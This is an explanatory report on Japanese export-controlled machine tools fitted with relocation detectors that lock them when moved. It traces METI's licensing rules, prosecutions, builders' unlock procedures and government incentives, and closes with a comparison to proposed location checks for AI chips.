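# Machine tools that lock when moved, as a precedent for self-monitoring AI chips

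## What are export-controlled machine tools, and why do their makers care where they end up?

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal and other hard materials. Factories use machine tools to make parts for almost every other machine, and Japan is among the largest producers. The most precise models can also make parts for nuclear weapons and missiles, so Japan, like other industrial countries, requires a licence to export them. Since the 2000s several Japanese builders have also fitted machines with a relocation detector, which senses when the machine has been moved and blocks its use until the maker supplies an unlock code. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed comparable features for AI chips, and some Japanese machine tools have had one in ordinary commercial use for close to two decades.

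### Accuracy, axes and what a machine can make

In a computer numerical control (CNC) machine, a computer steers the cutting. A programmer writes out the path, and motors move the tool or the workpiece along it. Lathes make round parts by spinning the workpiece against a tool, while milling machines spin the tool to carve flat or curved surfaces. King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* (2015) explains that manufacturers that need large numbers of similar metal parts often buy a self-contained CNC unit called a machining centre.

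Positioning accuracy is the distance between the point the program specifies and the point the machine reaches. On very good machines it is a few thousandths of a millimetre. An axis is a direction in which the computer can move the machine. The basic three are straight lines (left and right, forward and back, up and down), and more elaborate machines add rotations. The number of axes a machine can move at once matters more than the total number it has. A machine that moves five at once can tilt its tool as the tool travels, keeping it at the right angle across a curved surface such as a propeller blade. With fewer axes, the operator has to stop and reclamp the part in a new position, which adds a little error each time.

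These qualities matter to a weapons programme for much the same reason that they matter to a car maker. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning gas in a thin rotor at very high speed, and a rotor with small errors of shape or balance will shake itself apart. King's College London lists centrifuge components among the possible uses of a high-end machining centre, along with ballistic missile parts and the hemispheres of fissile material in a basic nuclear device. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which licenses sensitive exports, says in *安全保障貿易管理の最近の動向* (2025), a briefing on recent changes in export control, that a machine tool bought for car production can also make enrichment centrifuges. Switching between the two jobs requires only a new program, new cutters and new clamps, so an official could not tell from the machine alone which one its owner intended.

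Governments therefore control performance, which they can measure, and then ask about the user. During the Cold War, the Western allies and Japan coordinated their limits on trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, which barred the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Japan's current rules also depend on accuracy. An exporter can show whether a machine is controlled by using either a figure measured on that machine or one the builder has declared to METI for the whole model.

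### How Japan licenses a machine

Japan controls these exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The control list is a table attached to an order under the Act, and a METI ordinance sets the technical specifications for each entry. Entry 2(12) covers machine tools of nuclear concern. If a machine meets the specification, its exporter needs a licence for every destination and every buyer, even when shipping to its own factory abroad. Machines below the specification fall under a looser "catch-all" rule, which requires a licence if there is reason to think the goods will be used in a weapons programme. METI widened that rule for conventional weapons from October 2025, after learning that Russia and Belarus were using Japanese machine tools, electronic components and drone parts for military purposes.

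METI's *大量破壊兵器関連貨物・技術の輸出管理について* (1992), a circular amended several times, tells exporters of goods related to weapons of mass destruction to investigate the deal before they apply and to attach signed pledges to the application, including an assurance letter from the buyer. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) reproduces sample letters in its *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a notice to users. In one sample, the buyer promises to use the goods for civil purposes only and never to resell, move or re-export them. If this becomes unavoidable, the buyer must first get the exporter's written agreement, known as prior consent. The exporter may in turn need METI's approval, though METI waives this in some cases, such as the return of a machine to Japan.

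METI has narrowed the scope of prior consent, but only for newer letters. In fiscal 2012 it rewrote the standard letter so that an ordinary end user needs consent only for re-export, according to *誓約書制度見直しに関する要望等* (2015). That document is a list of requests to METI from the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), which speaks for Japanese exporters. Under the new form, an owner may pass a machine to another company in the same country only if the transfer is unavoidable and the new owner runs a civilian business and accepts METI's pledges. The form also asks for the serial number and, where it differs from the user's address, the place of use. Letters signed under the old rules remained in force and still required consent for a resale or a simple change of location. In July 2014, 21 builders counted 10,844 cases under old letters, half of them in China. One builder's records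 showed a customer in Thailand with 48 machines or other controlled items, 35 under old letters and 13 under new ones. CISTEC's fear that such customers would break a promise by mistake seems fair.

In a stock sale, a Japanese exporter ships machines to a foreign dealer, who finds the customers later. METI's *需要者等が確定していない場合の輸出許可等の取扱いについて* (2001), a notice on exports without a settled end user, requires the exporter to report every six months for about three years on whether the dealer has stored, resold, moved or re-exported the goods. METI later sought tighter conditions on stock sales to Southeast Asia. According to CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), which protests those conditions, METI's reason was that dealers and their customers kept breaking their written promises.

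The bulk licence, at the lenient end of the system, covers many shipments, so the exporter doesn't have to apply for each one. In 2025 METI opened one class of bulk licence to machines that have a relocation detector and are bound for certain countries.

### Three prosecutions

Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine shipped nine-axis and five-axis propeller-milling machines to the Soviet Union, after telling the Japanese government that the nine-axis models had only two axes. The government barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year. In *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the Tokyo District Court fined the company ¥2 million and gave two managers suspended prison terms. The convictions covered only cutter heads and software sent in 1984, because the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed.

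Mitutoyo makes measuring machines, which check parts rather than cut them. According to Lieggi and Toki's *The Mitutoyo Case*, the company used software that made its products look less accurate than they were, and inspectors found one of its machines, resold through Malaysia, at a site of Libya's former nuclear weapons programme. In June 2007 a Tokyo court fined the company ¥45 million and gave four former executives suspended sentences. The government also banned it from exporting any products for six months, and certain measuring machines for another two and a half years.

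Police raided the machine-tool builder Horkos on 31 July 2008. According to METI, the company had exported around 650 machines without a licence since 2000 by understating their specifications. In July 2009 a court fined it ¥47 million and METI stopped all its exports for five months. Shinshu University's *違反に対する罰則*, a table of penalties that doesn't name the firms, has an entry that appears to match this case and lists suspended prison terms of one to two and a half years for four current and former employees.

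The courts were lenient, but the companies suffered in other ways. King's College London reports an estimate that Toshiba Machine's lost year of trade cost it more than $100 million, and executives of its parent company resigned. Mitutoyo earned about 70 percent of its income from exports when the export ban took effect. Japan also tightened supervision after the Toshiba affair. *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*, in the Los Angeles Times, noted that the government had stiffened the export law and doubled the number of investigators watching sensitive exports, and the reforms of 1987 led to the creation of CISTEC. Violations continued, however, and METI's *外国為替及び外国貿易法違反企業に対する警告を行いました* (2023), a warning to a Yokohama company called SEALS, records unlicensed exports of machine tools and other goods to China, Vietnam and elsewhere from 2014 to 2022.

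A relocation detector would have done little about the central offence in any of the three prosecutions. Each time, the seller misdescribed its own product, and a company that falsifies its export papers could presumably also hand over an unlock code. The cases still gave builders a reason to fear the consequences if one of their machines turns up in the wrong place. They provide less evidence about what buyers do after a sale. Mitutoyo's Malaysian subsidiary sold the Libyan machine to associates of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a nuclear smuggling network, so the diversion went through the company itself. In the Horkos case, police said that the South Korean buyer, an ordinary company, might have resold its machines. *Japnese Bust Export Violator* (Lewis, 2008), a blog post by an arms-control specialist, treated the further suggestion that they had gone to North Korea or the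 Middle East as speculation.

### What happens after delivery

METI decides on a licence once, for a named user at a named address, but the machine then works for decades. METI's rules for used machines take this long life into account. A trader who wants to export a machine less than 20 years old based on a new accuracy measurement must have the builder confirm the figure and must notify METI. For older machines, the ordinary procedure is enough. In 2015, CISTEC estimated that the old assurance letters would stay in circulation for about another ten years because the goods last so long.

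JMTBA asks users to call their supplier before they scrap a machine, sell it in a merger, give it up in a bankruptcy, move it to escape a disaster or hand it over on a government's orders. Bankruptcy is probably the hardest of these for a paper system to handle. The company that signed the letter may no longer exist, and the creditor or liquidator who now holds the machine never signed anything and may not know about the letter. The exporter has no routine way to see that the machine has gone, so it depends on a call from someone who may have no reason to make one.

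Legitimate owners may also be tempted to resell their machines for extra money. In *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, a column in a US trade magazine, the magazine's editor, Vernyi, imagined a dealer offering a manufacturer in Eastern Europe 25 percent extra for a machine, no questions asked, on behalf of a client in Iran. He wrote that builders cannot control what happens to their machines in the resale market. He praised the Japanese builder Yamazaki Mazak, which had begun to fit a device that stops a machine from running after it is moved until the company issues a pass code.

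His example was invented, but broken promises are fairly common. In *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), a joint request to METI about machines with detectors, JMTBA and CISTEC conceded that machine tools accounted for nearly all breaches of assurance letters, meaning unauthorised moves, resales and re-exports. Most of the machines covered by such letters may never have gone near a weapons programme. A firm that moves a lathe to its second factory without asking breaks an old-style letter, and so does one that sells to a smuggler. An exporter in Japan cannot easily tell the two cases apart, and by the time it learns of the move, the machine may already be in use elsewhere.

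### The same difficulty with chips

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable of them to China, and it has changed the limits several times. Japan added advanced chips capable of high-performance parallel computing to its own control list in May 2025, for all destinations, according to METI. As with machine tools, the rules select products by performance, and the same product serves both civilian and military users. The licence check also happens only at the first sale. A buyer in a permitted country can then resell the chips or ship them across a border, and US prosecutors have charged people with sending chips to China through third countries. Chips are easier to move than machine tools. Each of Toshiba Machine's nine-axis mills weighed more than 220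 tonnes, while an AI chip on its circuit board weighs a few kilograms at most. People have since proposed building checks into the chip itself, including location verification (a technical test of whether a chip is where it should be), features that let someone other than the owner shut it off, and reporting on how heavily the owner uses it or for what purpose.

Japanese builders have already sold expensive equipment with this general kind of lock to customers who could have bought from other suppliers. Can we infer from their reaction whether buyers of AI chips would put up with location checks, shut-off features or usage reporting?

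## How does a relocation detector notice a move, lock the machine and release it?

Relocation detectors work in much the same way from one builder to the next. When a sensor registers a move, the CNC control stops the machine from running. The owner contacts the maker or its dealer, someone checks where the machine is and who has it, and the maker supplies an unlock code for the operator to enter. Builders differ in what their sensors detect and in how they check the location. How much trouble a detector causes an owner depends on how easily it trips and how long the machine then stands idle.

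### Sensing the move

Owners can often tell from a plaque on the machine that it has a detector. According to one plaque reproduced in JMTBA's guide for users, the system stops the machine "when a vibration beyond regulation is applied or when the machine is relocated". The maker also asks the owner to call its service office before moving the machine. On another plaque in the guide, which doesn't mention a detector, the maker asks only that the owner follow the law and report any export or resale.

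No single sensor measures both vibration and relocation well. An accelerometer, the kind of motion sensor found in a phone, measures shaking, and can register tilt because it also measures the pull of gravity. Riggers move a machine tool by jacking it up, rolling it or hanging it from a crane, and setting it down again, which produces jolts and tilts that ordinary cutting doesn't. But an accelerometer can't usefully measure how far the machine has gone, so a ten-metre move across the workshop can look much like a thousand-kilometre trip by lorry. A GPS receiver calculates its location from satellite signals, and shaking doesn't affect it. Riggers also have to unplug the machine before moving it, so a motion sensor must be able to register the jolt without mains power, whereas a position check can wait until the machine has power again.

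Builders publish little about which sensors they use, and even owners may not know. In the engineering forum thread *New Mazak center*, a member called dicer reported that his firm had bought a Mazak that would not start after a move, and asked whether the system used a switch or a strain gauge (a strip whose electrical resistance changes as the metal under it bends). Builders have an obvious reason not to answer such questions in public.

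### What METI counts as a move

A METI notice that took effect on 18 October 2010, replacing one from November 2009, set a standard for relocation detectors without prescribing a sensor. The exporter's licence application must include the maker's written guarantee that the device will reliably detect any move off the floor where the machine was first installed, and that the machine will then be unusable. METI's examples are moves to another factory, another building on the same site and another floor of the same building. Similar terms apply to the machine's operating software, which the exporter must supply together with a detector.

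The maker also promises to keep control of the unlock code and not to disclose it without the exporter's agreement. When someone requests the code, the maker must ask for that agreement at once. The exporter promises METI that it will then check whether the buyer has broken its pledge in the assurance letter. If all these conditions are met, METI lets the buyer sign a less restrictive letter.

The standard relies heavily on the maker's word. The notice contains no test that a device must pass and no limit on false alarms, and METI doesn't tell the maker how to establish where the machine has gone. The exporter's promise concerns the buyer's pledge, and the notice doesn't require anyone to visit the machine or take its coordinates. Requiring two companies to agree on each release could catch some mistakes, but when a builder exports its own machines, one company makes both checks.

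METI's standard is also a minimum. A machine can be moved around its original floor without triggering a device that only just meets the standard. A simple motion sensor is likely to be stricter, since it can't distinguish a short move from a long one.

### How makers check before they release the code

Citizen's relocation detector is the oldest that builders have described in any detail. Vernyi, in *Machine Tools as WMDs*, reported that Marubeni Citizen-Cincom, which sells Citizen's lathes in the United States, had put a motion detector on machines exported to Asian countries from 2001 and on all new machines from April 2007. After each move, the manufacturer has to issue a new password.

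*Miyano Jnc60 Repair Manual*, a scraped page on a file-download site, describes Citizen's procedure more fully, but its origin is doubtful. It reads like text by Marubeni Citizen-Cincom. According to this text, an alarm sounds and the machine shuts down when it changes position. The owner should contact the distributor before the move, so that the distributor can verify the location and confirm that it complies with export rules. The distributor then provides a new password at no extra charge. The dates and the password procedure agree with Vernyi's account, which makes the text more believable, but the alarm and the free password have no better source.

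Mazak's pass codes work in a similar way. According to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*, the code changes with each move, so an owner can't reuse an old one. Mazak also requires a code at first installation, which lets the company confirm that a new machine has reached the right customer. The article doesn't explain how Mazak's staff find out where a machine is when its owner calls. If the machine has only a motion sensor, they would have to rely on the caller, their own sales and service records, or a visit.

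According to DMG MORI's *Export Control*, a page describing the company's compliance system, every machine has a GPS-based device to prevent military use after an unauthorised sale or a bankruptcy. A machine moved without authorisation stays off. To unlock a machine, authorised export-control staff first register the coordinates of its intended location and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee then takes a GPS reading on site and confirms that it matches the registered coordinates.

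This has two advantages over a phone call. The company's own staff supply the coordinates before the visit, so the owner can't simply give an address that matches the machine's actual location. The procedure also splits the work between the people who approve the site and the person who travels to it, and it leaves a name on record if something goes wrong. But each release requires a visit, which is probably a small burden at first installation, when a technician has to come anyway, and a larger one when an owner moves an old machine to a town far from the nearest service office.

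In its *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines*, Komatsu asks customers to update the name and location of a machine's owner, and lists a "password for transfer detection" among the services it then provides. The list notes a fee for the compliance report and some maintenance work, but not for the password. Second-hand buyers have a reason to identify themselves, because registration brings spare parts, repairs and manuals as well as the password. Komatsu doesn't describe any check on the location that a customer registers.

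The closest thing to a public manual comes from Haas, a US builder whose machines can carry a comparable motion sensor. When the sensor trips, the machine shows alarm 9191, "Machine Moved". Haas set out the next steps for customers in a procedure dated November 2025:

1. The owner contacts the local Haas dealer, which opens a work order and provides a code for the location check.
2. The owner signs in to a phone app and enters the machine's serial number and the dealer's code.
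3. The owner photographs the front of the building, including a company name, logo or address, then the front of the machine and its serial-number plate.
4. Haas staff review the submission, typically within one business day. The app doesn't show whether it passed.
5. If it passes, the dealer can give the owner the code that resets the sensor. If it fails, Haas's export-compliance team contacts the owner for more information.

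Haas also uses this check before it provides a code that disables the sensor for five days, presumably so that an owner can make a planned move without setting off the alarm. Some optional equipment requires the same check before installation.

Haas gets evidence of location without sending anyone, but it relies on material that the owner collects. DMG MORI's procedure should be slower and harder to cheat. Neither company publishes figures on how often its check fails, so it's hard to judge how much DMG MORI's visit adds.

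### One model, two moves

Suppose a car-parts manufacturer in Thailand owns two identical Japanese machining centres. Each has a motion sensor that meets METI's standard and requires a new code after every move. The manufacturer has signed the less restrictive letter that METI allows for such machines, and it wants to move one of them to a new building on the same site.

The move doesn't need prior consent, because the machine stays in the country and neither its ownership nor the right to use it changes. The plaque still asks the owner to call the service office first. If the owner forgets, the machine is moved 200 metres and reconnected, but it won't start. The owner then calls the service office and gives the serial number and new location. The maker needs the exporter's consent to restart the machine, so the exporter checks that the buyer has kept its pledge before the maker releases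 a code. An owner who calls ahead could settle this before the move, but one who calls only after moving the machine on a Friday evening may have to wait until Monday. Komatsu's phone line, for instance, closes at weekends and on holidays.

Suppose that a dealer buys the second machine and ships it to a workshop in another country without telling anyone. The sensor responds just as it did to the first move, and the workshop's operator sees the same message, but the maker's records show a different owner in a different country. According to JMTBA's *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a notice for overseas subsidiaries and trading firms, the local dealer should inform the Japanese exporter when an owner proposes a resale or an export, and collect details of the destination and the intended use. The machine should stay where it is until the exporter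 has made a judgement.

If the workshop is harmless, the exporter can ask for the missing documents, and the maker can release the code once the exporter and, where necessary, METI are satisfied. If the workshop makes missile parts, or refuses to explain what it makes, the exporter should withhold its agreement and the machine stays locked. Vernyi wrote that a move across the plant was "no big deal" while a move to Pyongyang was a different story. The detector locks the machine in either case, so the outcome depends entirely on how people respond to the call. Someone at the maker has to answer the request, and the answer can only be as good as that person's information about the caller.

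If a military contractor buys the Thai company and leaves the first machine where it is, the relocation detector will not trip. To cover this gap, JMTBA asks dealers who are visiting a customer for some other reason to check whether the machine is still there and unaltered, whether the same user has it, and whether ownership or the right to use it has changed. They should also ask whether the user, or another company in the same building, does military work.

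### When the lock trips by mistake

The plaque's phrase about vibration means that a hard enough shock, such as a forklift hitting the machine or a crane dropping a load nearby, can lock a machine that hasn't been relocated. METI's standard pushes makers towards sensitive settings because they must guarantee that the device catches every move off the floor, and the notice doesn't penalise them for false alarms. The owner loses working time while the machine is locked. The makers' descriptions don't give false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether this happens once in a machine's life or several times a year.

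Earthquakes are the clearest case because they can shake every machine in a region at once, and Japan has many machine tools and many earthquakes. A 2015 graduation thesis from Kochi University of Technology on earthquake damage to machine tools noted that most of the machines that shifted or fell over in the 1995 Kobe earthquake had no anchor bolts or other fixings. In a survey it cites, metalworking companies in the affected area had installed more than 80 percent of their machines without fixing them down, partly to save money and partly to make the factory easier to rearrange.

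The thesis doesn't cover relocation detectors, but its findings are relevant to them in two ways. An unanchored machine that slides across the floor in an earthquake will very likely trip a motion sensor. After a large earthquake, hundreds of owners might need codes in the same week, from service offices that may have lost power or staff. Owners who leave their machines unanchored so that they can rearrange them would also trip a sensitive detector in normal business, and would have to call the maker each time they changed the layout.

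If an owner carries a machine out of a flooded building and it locks, the detector has worked correctly, even though the owner had good reason to move it. The maker could release such machines quickly if it already knew which customers were in the flood zone, but a rule that waived all checks after a disaster would also apply to machines that went missing in the confusion.

Shaking doesn't affect GPS, but GPS works poorly indoors. Satellite signals are faint at ground level, and a steel roof or thick concrete can block them or reflect them, which shifts the calculated position. An ordinary receiver is usually accurate to within several metres outdoors, but inside a factory the error can be much larger, or there may be no reading at all. GPS may therefore miss a move between neighbouring buildings on one site. It may also miss a move up one floor, because the machine's latitude and longitude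 stay the same and GPS measures height less accurately than horizontal position. A receiver alone would therefore struggle to guarantee what METI requires. DMG MORI calls its device "GPS-based", but the device may well include a motion sensor too and use the satellite reading mainly to confirm the site before release.

DMG MORI's staff also have to confirm that the planned and on-site readings are identical. Two GPS readings taken at the same spot rarely match exactly, so the company presumably accepts some difference. A narrow tolerance can reject a machine that is in the right place, while a wide one can accept a machine in the building next door. Haas's photographs help with this problem because a reviewer can compare the sign on the building with the customer's address when the phone's location is imprecise.

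### When nobody can issue the code

Under METI's standard, the manufacturer holds the unlock code, so the owner depends on the manufacturer for as long as the machine might move. JMTBA tells owners to contact their supplier first, and the manufacturer if they can't reach the supplier. It doesn't say whom to contact if the manufacturer no longer exists either. METI's 2010 notice doesn't provide for that case, for example by having the ministry or a trade body keep a copy of the codes. A company that takes over a failed manufacturer might keep the service running, but nobody has to promise this to the buyer in advance.

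A maker can also leave the country while staying in business. An owner may still be able to phone the head office, but a procedure like DMG MORI's requires an employee to visit the site, which may be impossible during a war or under sanctions. The maker could reasonably refuse to issue codes in those conditions, since it would have no good way to check who was asking. Even an honest owner whose machine locked after a forklift bumped it would then be unable to get a code.

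Most owners can accept this because they need the maker's help only after the detector has tripped. None of these makers describes a code that expires after a set time or a machine that must regularly contact the maker to keep running. A machine that stays on its foundations and receives no serious shock can keep cutting for decades after its builder has closed, though its owner could no longer move it or sell it as a working machine to a buyer elsewhere.

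## Why did Japanese builders fit the device, and what did the government offer in return?

Builders that fit a relocation detector take on years of phone calls, records and site checks, and their customers gain little from it. Some Japanese builders fitted one before METI asked them to. METI first praised them, then relaxed some paperwork for machines with a detector, and in 2014 made the detector compulsory for one type of sale.

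### The builders that went first

Citizen fitted detectors to lathes for Asian customers from 2001 and to all new machines from April 2007. Mazak's starting date is less certain. Vernyi's undated column on machine tools as weapons mentions an editorial he wrote that January praising Mazak's decision. He wrote the column after April 2007, in response to a mid-June New York Times story about A.Q. Khan's trade in machining codes for bomb parts. If that story was the newspaper's June 2008 report on electronic bomb designs from Khan's network, the editorial dates from January 2008 and Mazak probably made its decision in 2007.

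Vernyi thought other builders might have similar devices and not publicise them. They had a commercial reason to keep quiet, since few customers want to hear that a machine can lock itself. But a lock deters smugglers only if they know about it, which may be why some builders later put plaques on their machines.

Vernyi credited Citizen and Mazak with a direct part in the fight against terrorism and with going "beyond the letter of the law". He was an admirer, though, and a business motive fits the facts equally well. Mitutoyo's conviction in June 2007 came with a six-month ban on all its exports. To a builder that earns much of its income abroad, a sensor in each machine would seem an inexpensive way to reduce the risk of such a ban. The sensor wouldn't have saved Mitutoyo, but it would help a builder that had sold a machine honestly and later had to explain to METI how the machine reached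 the wrong factory.

Citizen's early start in 2001 is harder to explain this way. Inspectors had not yet found the Mitutoyo machine in Libya, and the Toshiba affair was more than a decade old. Citizen at first fitted the device only to machines for Asia, so it was probably worried about resale in particular markets.

The later extension of the device from Asian exports to all new machines closed a gap, since a dealer can buy a used lathe in a country that raises little concern and ship it to one that raises more. A single specification is also simpler to build and service, and salespeople don't have to tell Asian customers that only their machines have the lock. These are guesses about Citizen's reasons, but any builder considering the same step would have had to weigh them.

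### Praise in 2007

In a 2007 notice to exporters on strict export control, METI wrote that some machine tool companies had recently begun to introduce equipment that detects when exported goods are moved, and called this a sign of a positive attitude towards stronger controls. JMTBA and CISTEC quoted the passage in their 2021 request to METI. The notice's reference number contains the date 2 March 2007, so METI seems to have drafted it shortly before Citizen extended the device to all new machines and about three months before the Mitutoyo judgment.

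The passage contains no concession. Builders that fitted detectors filled in the same forms as those that didn't, and their customers signed the same letters. METI's approval still mattered to builders, because the ministry judges their licence applications and can inspect their compliance.

### Fewer permissions from 2009

The first practical reward came on 20 November 2009, when METI announced that exporters of machine tools with a detector could immediately start using a different assurance letter. The ordinary letter required the buyer to get the exporter's consent before moving the machine at all. Under the new letter, the buyer could move it within the country without consent, as long as neither the ownership nor the right to use it changed. Any sale, lease, transfer to a sister company or re-export still needed consent.

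Under the ordinary letter, for example, a Malaysian firm that wanted to move a controlled lathe between its factories had to write to the exporter and wait, and the exporter might have had to consult METI. Under the new letter, the firm could move the lathe without asking anyone. The exporter had a say only afterwards, when the firm needed a code.

METI gave up little in this exchange. A requirement to get consent before moving a machine works only if the owner remembers the letter, and a factory manager may never have seen a letter that his predecessor signed. The lock disables a moved machine whether or not anyone remembers the letter. METI also got the maker's written guarantees about the detector and the code.

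In October 2010 METI replaced this announcement with a formal export notice, signed by the head of its trade bureau. The 2009 text had covered only numerically controlled machine tools, the first item in entry 2(12). The notice kept the same conditions but extended the concession to the whole entry, which includes measuring machines such as Mitutoyo's, and changed "machine tool" to "goods" throughout.

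The concession in METI's 2010 notice lost much of its value within about two years. When METI rewrote the standard letter in fiscal 2012, it dropped the consent requirement for domestic moves by ordinary end users, whether or not their machines had a detector. A firm that bought a lathe after that could move it to another of its own factories without consent, but if the lathe had a detector, the firm had to call for a code before using it again. Builders that fitted the device were therefore selling a less convenient machine, and the notice now offered their new customers little in return.

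### A condition for dealers' stock in 2014

On 17 March 2014 METI added an entry to the questions and answers on its export-control website. From then on, it would accept stock sales of controlled machine tools to the group of destinations it calls region "ro" only if the machines had a detector. The region included China, India and much of Southeast Asia.

The change let Japanese exporters place controlled machines in dealers' stock in China and India, which they had not been able to do before. In its 2015 letter to METI, CISTEC accepted that this part made sense as export control. But the same rule was a restriction in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam, where METI had previously allowed stock sales without a detector. CISTEC objected to this and asked METI to exempt all seven.

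The device is more useful for stock sales than for most others. METI can examine the named user when it licenses an ordinary sale, but for a machine going into a warehouse it has to rely on the dealer to choose customers properly. A detector adds a second check, because the machine should lock when it leaves the warehouse and stay locked until the maker supplies a code. Before supplying it, the maker can ask who the customer is. The drawback is that every honest sale also triggers the lock.

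Besides citing its members' complaints about cost and service, CISTEC argued that the seven markets had no part in developing nuclear weapons, were close to Japan and bought many machine tools. It also argued that if dealers were breaking their promises, METI should get tougher with those dealers and leave the rest alone.

The argument about nuclear weapons is weak because a machine in a dealer's stock may be sent on to another country. The Mitutoyo machine that inspectors found in Libya had passed through Malaysia, which had no weapons programme of its own. The argument about dealers is better, since a uniform rule gives a dealer no credit for a clean record. But METI can only punish the dealers it catches, and they are hard to catch when a diverted machine keeps working, so a clean record may mean either that a dealer kept its promises or that nobody checked.

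With this rule, METI went from rewarding the detector to requiring it, at least for dealers' stock in region ro. Builders that had never wanted the device now had to fit it or stop selling controlled machines from stock in some of their nearest export markets.

### The request of October 2021

By 2021 the industry's main complaint was about breaches of the assurance letter. On 13 October that year, JMTBA and CISTEC jointly asked the head of METI's licensing division to stop treating an unauthorised move, resale or re-export as a breach if the detector had tripped and the machine could no longer cut. This would apply whether the owner had contacted the exporter before the event, was still discussing it, or had said nothing.

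They wanted two practical changes. The exporter would report the event on the form for prior consent instead of the form for breaches, and METI would not give the exporter corrective guidance. As proof, the exporter would attach three photographs:

- the whole machine, from an angle that includes the control panel
- the panel or another part that shows the detector has tripped
- the serial number

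They argued that a locked machine can't process anything, so nobody can use it for weapons work and the breach creates no security risk. They added that the industry had fitted detectors specifically to limit the danger when a customer broke its promise. They also argued that since METI had praised the practice in 2007, it should now give builders a concrete incentive.

A stronger argument than the one they put in writing is that the detector makes breaches visible, so a builder that fits it can end up with a worse record at METI than a competitor that doesn't. Suppose that a firm in Vietnam, under an old-style letter, sells a lathe fitted with the detector to a neighbour without asking. The lathe locks, the neighbour asks for a code, and the exporter learns of the sale and has to report a breach. Without the detector, the neighbour would have switched the lathe on, and the exporter might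 never have heard about the sale. A regulator that wants to learn about breaches has good reason not to punish the companies whose equipment reveals them.

The request still goes too far in one respect, because if METI treats owners who sell first and explain later the same as owners who ask first, owners have less reason to ask. The security argument also assumes that nobody can defeat the lock, and a photograph shows only that the machine was locked when the picture was taken. Even if a locked machine in a prohibited country never runs again, its new owner can remove parts or study how it was built. As a compromise, METI could have spared exporters the corrective guidance but still recorded the event as a breach by the buyer.

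The request also suggests that METI was not yet granting the exemption for fitted machines, since JMTBA and CISTEC would otherwise have had little reason to ask for it. Twelve years after the first concession, a builder could still receive official guidance on correcting the failure even if its lock had worked as designed.

### A bulk licence for four countries in 2025

The next incentive was access to a bulk export licence. In a notice dated 3 April 2025, METI made machine tools with a detector eligible for the "special general" bulk licence when exported to a new region, "ri", made up of India, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore. The change took effect on 28 May 2025. The licence also covers the operating software if the exporter supplies it with the machine and keeps the source code.

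METI attached several conditions to the licence. The exporter must know the end user, so it can't use the licence for dealers' stock, and it must get a signed end-use pledge before shipping. It must also tell METI beforehand which companies are in the deal, where the machine will be installed and what it will be used for. Every six months it must report its sales, even if it has made none, including prices, models and users' addresses, with copies of the pledges.

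The exporter therefore gives METI much the same information as it would in an individual application, but avoids repetition and waiting. Once METI has accepted a notification for a customer, the exporter doesn't have to list that customer again and can ship it more machines without a new licence. This matters most to a builder with a steady buyer, such as a car-parts group that adds a few machining centres each year. A builder that sells one machine to each of fifty small workshops has to notify METI about every workshop.

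METI presented the change to exporters as a simplification. Its May 2025 slides listed fitted machine tools for some destinations among the newly eligible goods. The slides omit another change in the notice's licence table. Before May 2025, all four countries belonged with the rest of region ro, where exporters could ship controlled machine tools under a "specific" bulk licence, which is for regular trade with an established partner. One way to qualify was to have obtained six export licences for the same importer within a year. For the four countries, the new table keeps this option for machines with a detector but has only a dash for machines without one.

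The table seems to show that exporters of unfitted machines lost a bulk licence in the same four countries where exporters of fitted machines gained one. Elsewhere in region ro, the specific bulk licence remains available with or without a detector. It seems odd that METI would treat an unfitted machine more strictly in Singapore than in the rest of the region. METI may have wanted to push builders to fit the device in the countries where it was offering the best terms, or the dash may result from splitting one of the table's columns into two.

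METI's new region includes Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, three of the seven countries CISTEC had argued for in the 2014 dispute, and India, one of the markets that the 2014 condition had opened. It leaves out Indonesia, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam, although CISTEC had argued for them on the same grounds. The new licence wouldn't have settled the dispute anyway, because it excludes stock sales, the subject of CISTEC's complaint.

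The same notice covers AI chips, which METI was then adding to the control list. It explains how exporters should calculate a chip's processing performance and which bulk licences they can use, depending on the type of chip and the group of destinations. METI made no separate category for chips that can verify their location, so a chip maker would not get an easier licence for adding that feature, although machine tool builders now get one in four countries for fitting the device.

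### Where builders can still choose

The steps so far look like this:

| Year | Rule | What the builder gained | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | None; Citizen and others fitted the device voluntarily | Some protection against diversion, and good publicity | Pay for the device and issue codes |
| 2007 | METI notice on strict export control | Official praise | Nothing new |
| 2009 | METI notice on prior consent for machine tools | Customers could move machines within the country without consent if ownership and right of use stayed the same | Guarantee the detector in writing and control the unlock code |
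| 2010 | METI notice replacing that of 2009 | The same concession for all goods in entry 2(12) | The same |
| 2014 | METI's condition for stock sales to region ro | Stock sales to China and India | Fit detectors to all controlled stock machines for the region, including markets where METI had not required them |
| 2025 | METI's revised bulk-licence rules | Special general bulk licence for India, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore | Fit a detector, identify the end user, get a pledge, notify METI and report every six months |

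These rules require the detector only for stock sales to region ro, under the 2014 rule, and for bulk licences in the four countries of region ri. A builder with a named customer can still apply for an individual licence for a machine without one, though METI may refuse. Exporters can get the same bulk licences with or without a detector for METI's most trusted destinations, and can't get them at all for the most restricted group. The 2025 incentive therefore works only for the destinations in between, where METI is willing to trust the buyer if it has some further assurance.

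METI's incentives can't explain why a builder puts the device on every machine it makes. Under Japanese licensing rules, a builder gains nothing by fitting it to a lathe for a customer in Germany. Builders that fit it to all their machines must see some other advantage, such as protection against resale or the convenience of a single design.

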